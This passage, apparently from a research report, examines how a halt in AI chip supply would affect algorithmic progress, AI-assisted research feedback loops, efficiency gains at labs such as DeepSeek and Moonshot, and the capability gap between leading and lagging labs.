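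Constant compute is a fair approximation of a long cut-off in chip deliveries, since the world's stock stayed between about three quarters and twice its starting size for three years in both cases in Section 4. An individual lab's compute might still change. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's stock grew. If the world's stock stopped growing, OpenAI could add compute only by taking chips from other users.

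### Could more researchers make up for missing chips?

The model treats experimental compute as the only input to better methods. Whitfill and colleagues chose this partly to keep the mathematics simple, and they also tested a version that includes human researchers as an input. In that version, if staff numbers kept growing 1.6-fold a year, as they had at OpenAI, halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent instead of 50. By the same arithmetic, if compute stopped growing entirely, time horizons would eventually grow at about a tenth of their normal rate.

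That version fixes in advance how easily researchers can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, a lab can make up for missing compute with enough extra research labor. If it is below 1, compute limits research output no matter how much labor the lab adds. Suppose compute and labor are equally important at the start, and a lab with a fixed stock of chips increases its research labor tenfold. At an elasticity of 2.58, its research output rises about 4.6-fold. At 0.5, output rises 1.8-fold, and no amount of labor could more than double it. At zero, output does not rise.

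Progress might slow only modestly, because better researchers can choose experiments more carefully, or run small ones and predict what would happen at full scale. But it might slow more sharply, because at some point a lab has to test an idea in a large and expensive run.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 company-years of data between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If labs responded by using far more compute per employee, the two inputs must be easy to swap. A simple version of this calculation gave an elasticity of 2.58.

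The second version accounted for the growing size of frontier models. Experiments near the frontier need more compute as models grow, so each one can become more expensive even while chips get cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, the elasticity was about zero.

Neither result is reliable. The second estimate could be badly wrong, as Whitfill and Wu say, because they had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments each lab could run, so it is hard to see in the data whether a lab changed that number. If the first estimate were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed it, but it did.

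The data also come from years in which compute became cheaper and more plentiful. A shock would make it scarcer and more expensive, and none of the 27 observations shows how a lab copes with less compute than it had planned for. Cunningham and colleagues propose a survey that could help, asking lab managers to estimate how much faster their teams would work with twice the researchers or twice the chips.

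### Could AI systems keep research going?

Hiring ten times as many human researchers would take years. AI systems that do research could multiply much faster, and better methods would let the same chips run more of them. This could lead to a software-only acceleration, which Tom Davidson has analyzed in several co-authored papers. AI systems would improve algorithms, the better algorithms would produce more capable AI researchers, and progress would speed up without new chips. A hardware shock would then slow AI much less, at least for labs that had such systems.

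Whitfill and Wu work out when an intelligence explosion could happen with a fixed stock of chips. If labor can easily replace compute, research only has to be productive enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which they consider possible. If labor can't easily replace compute, an explosion would happen only if ideas became easier to find as methods improved. They consider this implausible because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion on their own.

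Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the feedback in 2026. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that needs no growth in outside inputs such as human labor and training compute, which is close to what a freeze would test. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Their calculation has three parts:

1. **Research and methods.** Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year, so a given percentage increase in research effort eventually brings about the same percentage improvement in methods.
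2. **Methods and capability.** Improving methods about 2.7-fold has the same effect as using 2.7 times more training compute, which raises a model's index score by about 6.5 points.
3. **Capability and research.** The loop sustains itself if those 6.5 points make research at least 2.7 times more productive, which works out at about 15 percent for each point.

The third part is the least certain. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, below the 15 percent threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineers' tasks are only part of research. In METR's survey,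 technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

The freeze formula can include this feedback. When better methods also improve the AI systems that do research, they offset part of the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which has the same effect as a smaller *b*. The table uses the same starting values as before and assumes the productivity gain applies to all research.

| Research speed-up from 16 index points | Productivity gain per point | Algorithmic gain after a two-year freeze | Time horizon after a two-year freeze |
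|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 2 times | 4% | 4.2 times | 1.9 times |
| 4 times | 9% | 5.4 times | 2.2 times |
| About 12 times (the threshold) | 15% | 12 times | 3.1 times |

At the 2026 estimate, AI help with research would recover only a small part of the lost progress. Even at the threshold, where methods improve as fast as before, time horizons would grow about threefold in two years instead of tenfold, because training runs would have stopped growing. Capabilities would stay on their old path only if the feedback were well above the threshold, so that methods improved fast enough to make up for the missing compute.

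It may be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64 percent of the time when choosing between options in AI research, compared with 50 percent for Anthropic's 2025 models. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That last figure is weak evidence about research, since a lab can produce far more code without discovering better methods any faster.

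AI systems that do research also need chips, and in a freeze a lab would have to run them on the same stock that it uses for experiments, training and customers. OpenAI's 100-fold increase was possible partly because its total compute was growing so quickly and the starting share was probably small.

Research tasks that AI cannot do also limit progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that must all be done, some of which only humans can do. In the model, more efficient AI supplies more research labor from the same chips, but the set of human-only tasks shrinks only as AI becomes more capable. The model leaves out most other uses of compute in research, including experiments, so it may understate the effect of a shortage.

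Another risk is that better methods may depend on bigger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that methods for pretraining, the first stage of training, improved 2.5-fold a year for frontier-sized models but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones (discussed in Cunningham and colleagues). In the extreme case, an improvement has no benefit until a lab has enough compute to use it. Capabilities would then level off during a compute freeze, however many AI systems a lab used for research. But labs may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to keep scaling up. If they expected a long freeze, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well on the chips they already had (see Section 6).

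## Does scarcity push researchers to find algorithms that make up for it?

Scarcity probably pushes researchers toward methods that need less compute, but these are unlikely to make up for most of a large shock. The best evidence comes from Chinese labs under US export controls, whose efficiency seems to have improved at about the field's normal pace. Many new methods take little compute to invent, but the ones that mattered most in the past help mainly in large training runs. After two years without new chips, a lab might be a year to a year and a half behind its plans, and methods developed in response to scarcity might recover four to six months of that.

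### How much extra progress would a lab need?

Algorithms improve every year whether or not chips are scarce. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about 3.5-fold a year. Only progress beyond that pace can offset a supply shock, so an efficient new method from a lab short of chips does not by itself show that scarcity speeds up algorithmic progress.

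Suppose a lab planned to triple its compute and improve its methods 3.5-fold every year, but receives no new chips for two years. It ends up with a ninth of the compute it planned. Under the plan, its effective compute would have grown about 110-fold, ninefold from chips and 12-fold from methods. To match that on its old chips, the lab would have to improve its methods 10.5-fold a year.

If methods kept improving at the usual pace, the lab would be about 11 months behind its plan. But a freeze would probably slow that improvement too. In the illustrative model in Section 5, methods improve only 3.5-fold during a two-year freeze, so scarcity would have to produce a further 31-fold improvement for the lab to stay on plan.

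| Extra gain in methods from scarcity over two years | Delay if ordinary progress continues | Delay if the freeze slows ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 months | 18 months |
| 2 times | 8 months | 14 months |
| 3 times | 6 months | 12 months |
| 9 times | None | 6 months |

### What economic theory predicts

The economist John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when one input becomes more expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that firms want to cut their total costs, and a dollar saved on a cheap input is worth as much as a dollar saved on an expensive one.

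In *Directed Technical Change* (2002), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu models two forces that determine which input inventors try to make more productive. A scarce input is expensive, so getting more out of each unit is more valuable. But firms use more of an abundant input, so a method that improves it has a larger market. The first force is stronger if the inputs are hard to substitute for each other (an elasticity of substitution below 1), and the second is stronger if they are easy to substitute.

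Section 5 gave two estimates of this elasticity for AI research, about zero and 2.58. A chip shortage would lead labs to work on getting more out of each chip if the lower estimate is right, but they would gain more by making their researchers more productive if the higher one is. The incentive to save compute is therefore strongest when a shortage does the most damage.

*When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2010) argues that scarcity of an input encourages technologies that lower the value of one more unit of it and discourages those that raise that value, so the effect on innovation overall depends on which kind of technology is involved. For AI, a method that lets a small training run match a large one makes extra chips less valuable, so a chip shortage would encourage labs to look for such methods. A model design whose advantage grows with the size of the run makes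 extra chips more valuable, so labs short of chips would have less reason to look for it.

A long shortage might therefore shift research toward small runs, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, and some academic labs already work this way. A short shock would give labs much less reason to change, because a lab that expected new chips within months could wait for them.

### DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the most prominent example of a lab that did well with limited chips. In October 2022 the United States barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. Nvidia then designed the H800 for Chinese customers. The H800 could do arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with neighboring chips at about half the speed. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, which it released in December 2024. A month later it released R1, a version of V3 trained to reason at length before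 answering.

V3 combined several ways of saving compute and memory:

- **Mixture of experts.** The model consists of many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, but activates only 37 billion at a time.
- **Latent attention.** V3 stores a compressed record of the text it has already processed, which saves memory.
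- **Low-precision arithmetic.** DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones.
- **Multi-token prediction.** V3 learned to predict more than one token ahead, which gets more out of the same training text.
- **Managing traffic between chips.** Engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to handle communication.

Only the last of these was clearly a response to export controls, which had slowed the links between chips. The others would save any lab money, and some came from outside DeepSeek. Google researchers had worked on mixture of experts for years, and Meta researchers had proposed multi-token prediction. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 17 innovations used in V3, five of which DeepSeek developed.

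R1's main advance was in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. The model attempted problems whose answers a program could check, and training reinforced the approaches that worked. This stage cost about $294,000, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

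The V3 figure leaves out earlier research and test runs. If final training runs made up the same share of R&D compute at DeepSeek as at OpenAI or Z.ai (Section 5), DeepSeek would have spent about $45 million to $58 million on R&D compute. This estimate is rough because those shares cover all the models each company released over about a year.

Even so, V3's final training run was cheap. The Stanford AI Index estimated the compute cost of training at $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. V3 cost about a fourteenth as much as GPT-4 and came out 21 months later, so costs fell about 4.5-fold a year. According to Barnett, a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year as it did the year before. That leaves about a 3.5-fold gain a year from better methods, the same as Whitfill and colleagues' estimate for the whole field. The true gain was probably larger,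 because V3 was also a better model than the original GPT-4. The two cost figures were calculated differently, though, so the comparison is rough.

The comparison with Llama better supports the idea that scarcity helps. Meta released that model only five months before V3 and spent about 30 times as much on it. But Meta had avoided mixture of experts because it wanted a simpler design that would train reliably. Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (2025) argues that DeepSeek's efficiencies resulted from the chip ban, and that companies able to buy the best chips had understandably not pursued similar gains but would now copy them. On this view, scarcity mainly pushed DeepSeek to use savings that richer labs had passed over, each of which a lab can adopt only once.

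DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet Waves in July 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. He also estimated that the best Chinese labs needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. Stratechery reports that DeepSeek's success, despite its efficiency, sharply increased Chinese demand for the H20, another chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules.

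### Kimi K3

In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup with about 300 employees, released Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reported that early assessments put it level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but behind the strongest American models. The week before, SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese labs had too little compute to truly reach the frontier.

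K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 104 billion of them at a time, nearly three times as many as V3, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Moonshot also made one change that reduces the memory and computation needed for long texts and another that lets each layer of the model choose which earlier layers to draw on, as *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains.

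Moonshot says on its Kimi website that these changes, along with a sparser mixture of experts and better training and data recipes, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient at turning compute into capability as its predecessor, Kimi K2. K2 came out in July 2025, so the gain took about a year, which is slower than the estimated 3.5-fold yearly gain for the field. However, Moonshot's figure may not cover every stage of training. Moonshot had also learned from other labs' savings. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a form of latent attention similar to DeepSeek-V3's.

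It is unclear how scarce Moonshot's chips were. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, probably to train its models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said that Moonshot's small, talented team had made up for much of its lack of compute, but also that Chinese companies could easily rent GPUs abroad.

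Moonshot was short of chips to serve its customers. Within days of K3's release, it suspended new subscriptions because demand was close to the limit of its capacity, according to The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026). K3 was only slightly cheaper to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at an average of $0.94 per task compared with $1.04, according to The Decoder. Moonshot later looked for more advanced Nvidia chips to build its next model, according to Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage*.

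### Did distillation do some of the work?

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can save a great deal of compute. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), the small language model DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the model it learned from while using about 3 percent of that model's training compute. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale and of switching access methods to avoid detection.

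Outsiders disagree about how much of K3's performance distillation could explain. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone." But a British government test found K3 far behind frontier models in cyber skills, and its mathematics was also weak. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that these gaps could be a sign of distillation, since a model may learn the skills in its training examples without gaining the teacher model's full range.

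If Moonshot did rely heavily on distillation, K3 would be weaker evidence that scarcity leads to better algorithms, because some of the compute behind its abilities would have been Anthropic's.

Distillation would also do little for the most advanced lab in a worldwide shortage. It reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities, but it requires a stronger model to learn from. The leading lab could still distill its own large models into smaller ones that take less compute to run, which would free some chips for research.

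### Does invention itself need compute?

Many important ideas needed little compute. Barnett estimated the compute that researchers used to develop 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with hardware no more powerful than eight H100s, and about half with no more total computation than OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2. Nine needed negligible computation because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, although testing some of them still took many chips.

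A frontier lab that lost two years of chip deliveries would still have far more than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they are very tight, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

However, his estimates cover only the experiments researchers published when they introduced each idea. They leave out failed attempts and most of the later work to check that an idea still helps in a large model. Excluding the negligible cases, the compute per innovation also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s.

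The benefits of an idea that takes little compute to find may also depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to train language models 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without various improvements. Together, the improvements they tested cut compute 7.9-fold, and adding others from published studies brought the total to less than 100-fold.

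Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods that work better in larger runs. The transformer, which nearly all current language models use, replaced an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that switching to early transformers cut the compute needed at 2023 training budgets by a factor of 352. This switch and a better way of dividing compute between model size and training data account for 88 percent of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

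The original transformer experiments ran on a single machine with eight GPUs, but labs gained most of the transformer's benefit by building much larger models. In Acemoglu's terms, the transformer made extra chips more valuable. Scarcity gives labs less reason to look for methods like this, and a freeze would stop the benefits of existing ones from growing.

The extrapolation is uncertain because the experiments used at most about 10<sup>18</sup> operations, while the estimates reach up to 10<sup>23</sup>, 100,000 times more. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data and did not cover reinforcement learning.

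There is also evidence that people can make fast progress on small training runs when they try. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Larger training runs cannot explain this gain, because the target was small and fixed. But the rate is far below the 10.5-fold a year that a lab would need to make up fully for two years without new chips.

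### How fast do methods improve?

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. A 2026 Epoch AI article by Anson Ho compares studies by Ho and colleagues, Whitfill and colleagues, and Scher.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute needed | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | 3.5-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6-, 10- or 20-fold, depending on method | 2 to 400 |
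| Scher (2025) | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI's best guess (2026) | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

One reason is that companies rarely publish how much compute they used, so researchers have few reliable data points. They often compare models of similar ability and measure how much less compute the newer ones needed. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed for the same performance kept falling at that rate for a year, it would fall about 240 million-fold.

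Statistical models avoid such extremes but rely on strong assumptions. Ho's 2024 study assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time, and he says correcting for this could make the estimated rate up to nine times slower. Most estimates also miss much of the progress in later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, though Ho tries to include it in his 10-fold guess.

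The estimates may also count better data as better algorithms. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the gains came from data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared improvements in models with improvements in training text since 2019. They write that a naive reading of their results would attribute most progress from 2019 to 2024 to better data, but caution against taking it at face value.

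The benefits of better data may depend less on the size of the training run than those of a new model design, which would be fairly good news for a lab short of chips. Ho notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is probably the reason. But he adds that the benefits of better data could also depend on scale.

The rate matters because the faster methods improve, the less time a lab loses from a given shortage of chips. If methods improve 3-fold a year, a ninefold shortfall in compute would set a lab back 24 months. At 10-fold a year the delay would be about 11 months, and at 20-fold about nine. These figures assume that methods would keep improving at the same rate without new chips. That assumption fails if the faster estimates mostly reflect the growth of training runs.

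### How much could scarcity offset, and when?

The quickest gains would come from compute-saving methods that labs already know about but have not adopted. Engineers could implement some of these within months, especially in the software that runs models for customers. But frontier labs were already short of chips in 2026, so they had probably adopted many of these methods before any new shock.

AI systems could help search for more ways to save compute, but the easy ones may run out quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress nearly stopped once spending reached a few thousand dollars per run.

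Over the next year or two, labs could move researchers toward better data and toward methods for smaller runs, but they would have fewer chips than planned to test whether these methods work in large models. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Ho doubts that big savings at a fixed training size are easy to find, since researchers would probably have found them already. According to the theory of induced innovation, though, labs with growing supplies of chips had less reason to look, which partly answers his doubt.

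An extra twofold to threefold gain over two years seems a reasonable guess. The comparison of V3 with GPT-4 suggests little or no extra gain, while the comparison with Llama suggests a much larger one that labs could not repeat. A twofold to threefold gain would shorten the delays in the first table by about four to six months, leaving labs six to eight months behind their plans if ordinary progress continued, or 12 to 14 months behind if it slowed.

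The delay would also take time to appear. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) guessed that AI progress might slow two to three years after growth in compute did. If that is right, a two-year shock would end before ordinary progress slowed much, and the shorter delays would be more likely. The model in Section 5 implies a much faster slowdown, with methods improving at half their original rate after about ten months. In a longer shock, the compute shortfall would grow every year, and researchers would already have used the easiest savings.

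## Would a shock widen or narrow the gap between leading and lagging labs?

A chip supply shock would probably widen the gap between frontier labs and small companies that rent chips by the hour, because cloud providers short of chips serve their own teams and largest customers first. Among the frontier labs, a halt in deliveries would mostly stop existing gaps in compute from growing, and the lab with the most ambitious plans would fall furthest short of them. Lagging labs could keep using the chips they already had to copy the leaders. But a given gap in compute takes longer to close when everyone's progress slows, so they could end up more months behind even with the same share of the world's chips.

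### Compute, capability and months

A gap in compute is a ratio, such as one lab having twice as many chips as another. A gap in capability is the difference between what the two labs' best models can do, measured by benchmark scores or time horizons. A gap in months is how long ago the leader's best model was as good as the follower's best model is now.

If two labs' effective compute grows at the same rate, the gap in months is:

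months = 12 × ln *R* / ln *G*

Here *R* is the ratio between the labs' effective compute, and *G* is the factor by which effective compute grows each year. A lab with half the leader's effective compute is six months behind when effective compute grows fourfold a year, but about 20 months behind when it grows 1.5-fold. The first column of the table uses the growth rate of the lab in Section 6 that planned to triple its compute and improve its methods 3.5-fold every year.

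| Gap in effective compute | Growth of 10.5-fold a year | Growth of 4-fold a year | Growth of 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.5 months | 6 months | 20.5 months |
| 3 times | 5.5 months | 9.5 months | 32.5 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 20 months | 68 months |

A shock need not change the gap in capability. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that a lab with twice the effective compute has a time horizon about 37 percent longer, however fast the field is moving.

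The lag in months would grow gradually after the shock rather than jump at once, because the leader passed the follower's current level while progress was still fast. If growth in effective compute fell from 4-fold to 1.5-fold a year, a follower with half the leader's effective compute would be six months behind at first, 14.5 months behind a year later, and 20.5 months behind eventually. Someone who tracked only the lag in months would think the leader was pulling away, even though the follower still had half the leader's effective compute.

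A slowdown has the opposite effect on a follower held back by time rather than chips. Suppose a lab has as much compute as the leader but needs three months to copy each advance. When effective compute grows 10.5-fold a year, the lab trails the leader by a factor of 1.8 in effective compute. At 1.5-fold growth it trails by a factor of only 1.1, so its models would be much closer to the leader's. Whether a shock narrows the capability gap therefore depends on why the follower is behind.

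### How far behind are the followers?

Most published measures compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Many of the best open models are Chinese. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index (Section 5). AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests hacking skills. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran benchmarks of coding, research and office work for SemiAnalysis.

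| Models | What the test measures | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open models, January to May 2026 | General capability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models, average since 2023 | General capability | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
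| Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 | Coding, research and office work | 4.8 and 6 months | Cloutier and colleagues |

It is hard to say whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's overall estimate grew by a month between October 2025 and its latest update in May 2026. AISI's estimate was 6 to 10 months for earlier open models and has since shrunk. Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open models took to pass the first closed model of each new type. Open models took 8.5 months to pass OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and 6 months or less to pass the first models of the current generation, which are built for long tasks.

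The gap in capability can be larger than a lag in months suggests. The four-month lag that Epoch AI reports corresponds to about 8 points on its index, but OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain 8 points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The two figures differ partly because the frontier advances in jumps and because the lag depends on which closed model is treated as the match. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 equaled a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier but scored 51 on another index, compared with 60 for the best closed model.

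Benchmarks may also overstate the capabilities of lagging labs' models, since developers can train on tasks that closely resemble public tests. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work.

### Who gets the chips when they are scarce

During the GPU shortage of 2026, The Information reported that Microsoft and other cloud providers were diverting GPUs to their own teams and bigger customers (*Microsoft Tightens Grip on GPUs, Pressuring AI Customers*, April 2026). Smaller firms had to compete for the remaining servers at higher prices. Some were startups backed by Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz and other large investors, so a lack of money was not the only problem.

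Cloud providers' stricter terms also exclude small labs even when chips are available. Startups could once rent a cluster without a long commitment. Providers now require multiyear contracts, often with as much as 30 percent paid in advance, and sometimes ask for a guarantor, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a republished Wall Street Journal story. It describes a startup that needed 120 GPUs for a two-month training run in 2025 and could not find a suitable contract. At an assumed $5 per GPU-hour, that run would cost about $860,000. A three-year contract for the same GPUs would cost $15.8 million, with a 30 percent advance of $4.7 million, more than five times the cost of the run.

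The frontier labs also had to search for chips, but they had more ways to get them. A surge in demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had left the company short of compute and contributed to frequent outages. In late March its co-founder Tom Brown visited Elon Musk, who had publicly criticized Anthropic, to negotiate. In May Anthropic announced that it would rent more than 300 megawatts of capacity from SpaceX, in a deal worth up to $45 billion. Anthropic also asked Meta for chips, but Meta declined for the time being. In a shock, a lab without enough chips of its own might depend on whether a rival would rather earn money renting out chips or use them to get ahead.

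Anthropic has reduced this risk by renting compute from several companies. Ojha, in *Anthropic’s Compute Speedrun*, lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Fluidstack and SpaceX. This limits the damage if one withdraws, though it would not help much if all of them stopped receiving new chips.

Owning chips, holding long contracts, having cash, and getting priority from suppliers therefore all tend to widen the gap. Cash helps a lab outbid others for existing chips, but CNAS points out that long-term contracts cover much of wafer and memory production, which leaves no extra capacity to buy at any price. If demand is inelastic, a loss of supply also raises chip owners' total rental income (Section 3), so a company that both rents out chips and trains models could spend the extra income on its own lab.

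A long contract is also much safer if the chips are already running. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, told the Journal that suppliers had announced many projects, then canceled them or built much less than promised. Arcee, a startup that develops open models, lost a deal for capital and compute when its partner's data center fell behind schedule. A halt in chip deliveries would cause many more failures like this, hitting the labs that had signed the largest contracts for future capacity.

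A company that owns chips may not give them to its AI lab. Google moved compute to another project from a team led by Noam Shazeer, a prominent researcher it had paid $2.7 billion to bring back. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, had complained that long-term research received too little compute. In a severe shortage, Google would have to ration its chips among its cloud customers, search engine and researchers.

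### What a halt would cost the leaders

A halt in chip deliveries would cause the largest shortfall, relative to plan, at the lab that expected to grow fastest. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025 (Section 5). After a year without new chips, a lab that planned to quadruple its compute would have a quarter of what it expected, and one that planned to double it would have half.

A halt in chip deliveries would stop the gap from widening but would not close it. Suppose a leader has 200 chips and plans to quadruple them, while a follower has 100 and plans to double them. After a year of normal deliveries, the leader would have 800 and the follower 200, a fourfold gap. If deliveries stopped, the gap would remain twofold.

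If the two labs have equally good methods, a year without new chips would nearly double the follower's lag in months compared with normal deliveries, even though it would halve the follower's expected disadvantage in compute. This assumes that methods improve 3.5-fold in a normal year and 2.3-fold in a year without new chips, as in Section 5's model. The follower would start about three months behind. A year later, it would be about six months behind with normal deliveries and 11 months behind without them.

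Serving customers could narrow the gap more, because it takes chips from the leader's research (Section 1), while a small lab with few users can keep most of its chips on research. With the R&D shares in Section 5, about half for OpenAI and 95 percent for Z.ai, a tenfold gap in total compute would be only about a fivefold gap in research compute. But the leader's customers also pay for its next chips, so when deliveries resumed it would have more money to spend and probably more chip orders waiting.

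### Efficiency gains help leaders and followers differently

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why falling costs let followers reproduce old capabilities without necessarily catching up. In their model, the performance *p* that a lab can reach by spending *i* dollars on training compute is:

*p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*))

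Cheaper chips provide more computing operations per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance from each operation. Either improvement has two effects. The access effect makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more labs can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets every lab get more performance from the same budget, and the leaders use the improvement to move further ahead. Large investors therefore reach each new capability before smaller ones do.

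A supply shock makes *f*<sub>h</sub> worse for everyone who buys or rents chips at the market price. Whether old capabilities keep getting cheaper depends on the size of the shock. If a fifth of the supply disappeared and rents rose 56 percent (Section 3), a year of ordinary progress in methods would still make a given level of performance about 2.2 times cheaper to reach. If deliveries stopped for a year, rents rose 6.8-fold and methods improved only 2.3-fold, reaching the same performance would cost about three times as much. These estimates assume that rents would otherwise have stayed flat, and the 6.8-fold figure is uncertain. They suggest that a mild shock would slow the spread of capabilities to small labs and a severe one could reverse it for a while. Labs with their own chips or fixed rents would not face the higher price.

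Pilz and colleagues then relax their assumptions, and two of the changes matter in a shock. First, leaders have increased their spending on compute much faster than other labs, which widens their lead. A halt in deliveries would stop them from turning more money into more chips. Second, leaders have become more secretive. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. If a shortage made better methods the main source of advantage, leaders would have even more reason to keep them private.

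Followers can also catch up when leaders approach a performance ceiling, a point beyond which more compute adds little. Handwritten digit recognition reached one in the early 2000s, when programs were more than 99 percent accurate. A freeze in compute is only partly like a ceiling, because the leader can still improve its methods. A follower gains from those new methods and from any older ones it has not yet copied, until it has copied them all and only the gap in compute remains.

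### How much can a follower copy on old chips?

Training a model that nearly matches last year's frontier does not take many chips. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about an eleventh of its speculative estimate for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the Capabilities Index, to GPT-5's 150. At the chip speeds and utilization that Denain and Wu assume for training runs, about 3,000 H800s could do Kimi K2.5's training computation in three months. If the supply of new chips stopped, most of the serious followers would still have at least that many.

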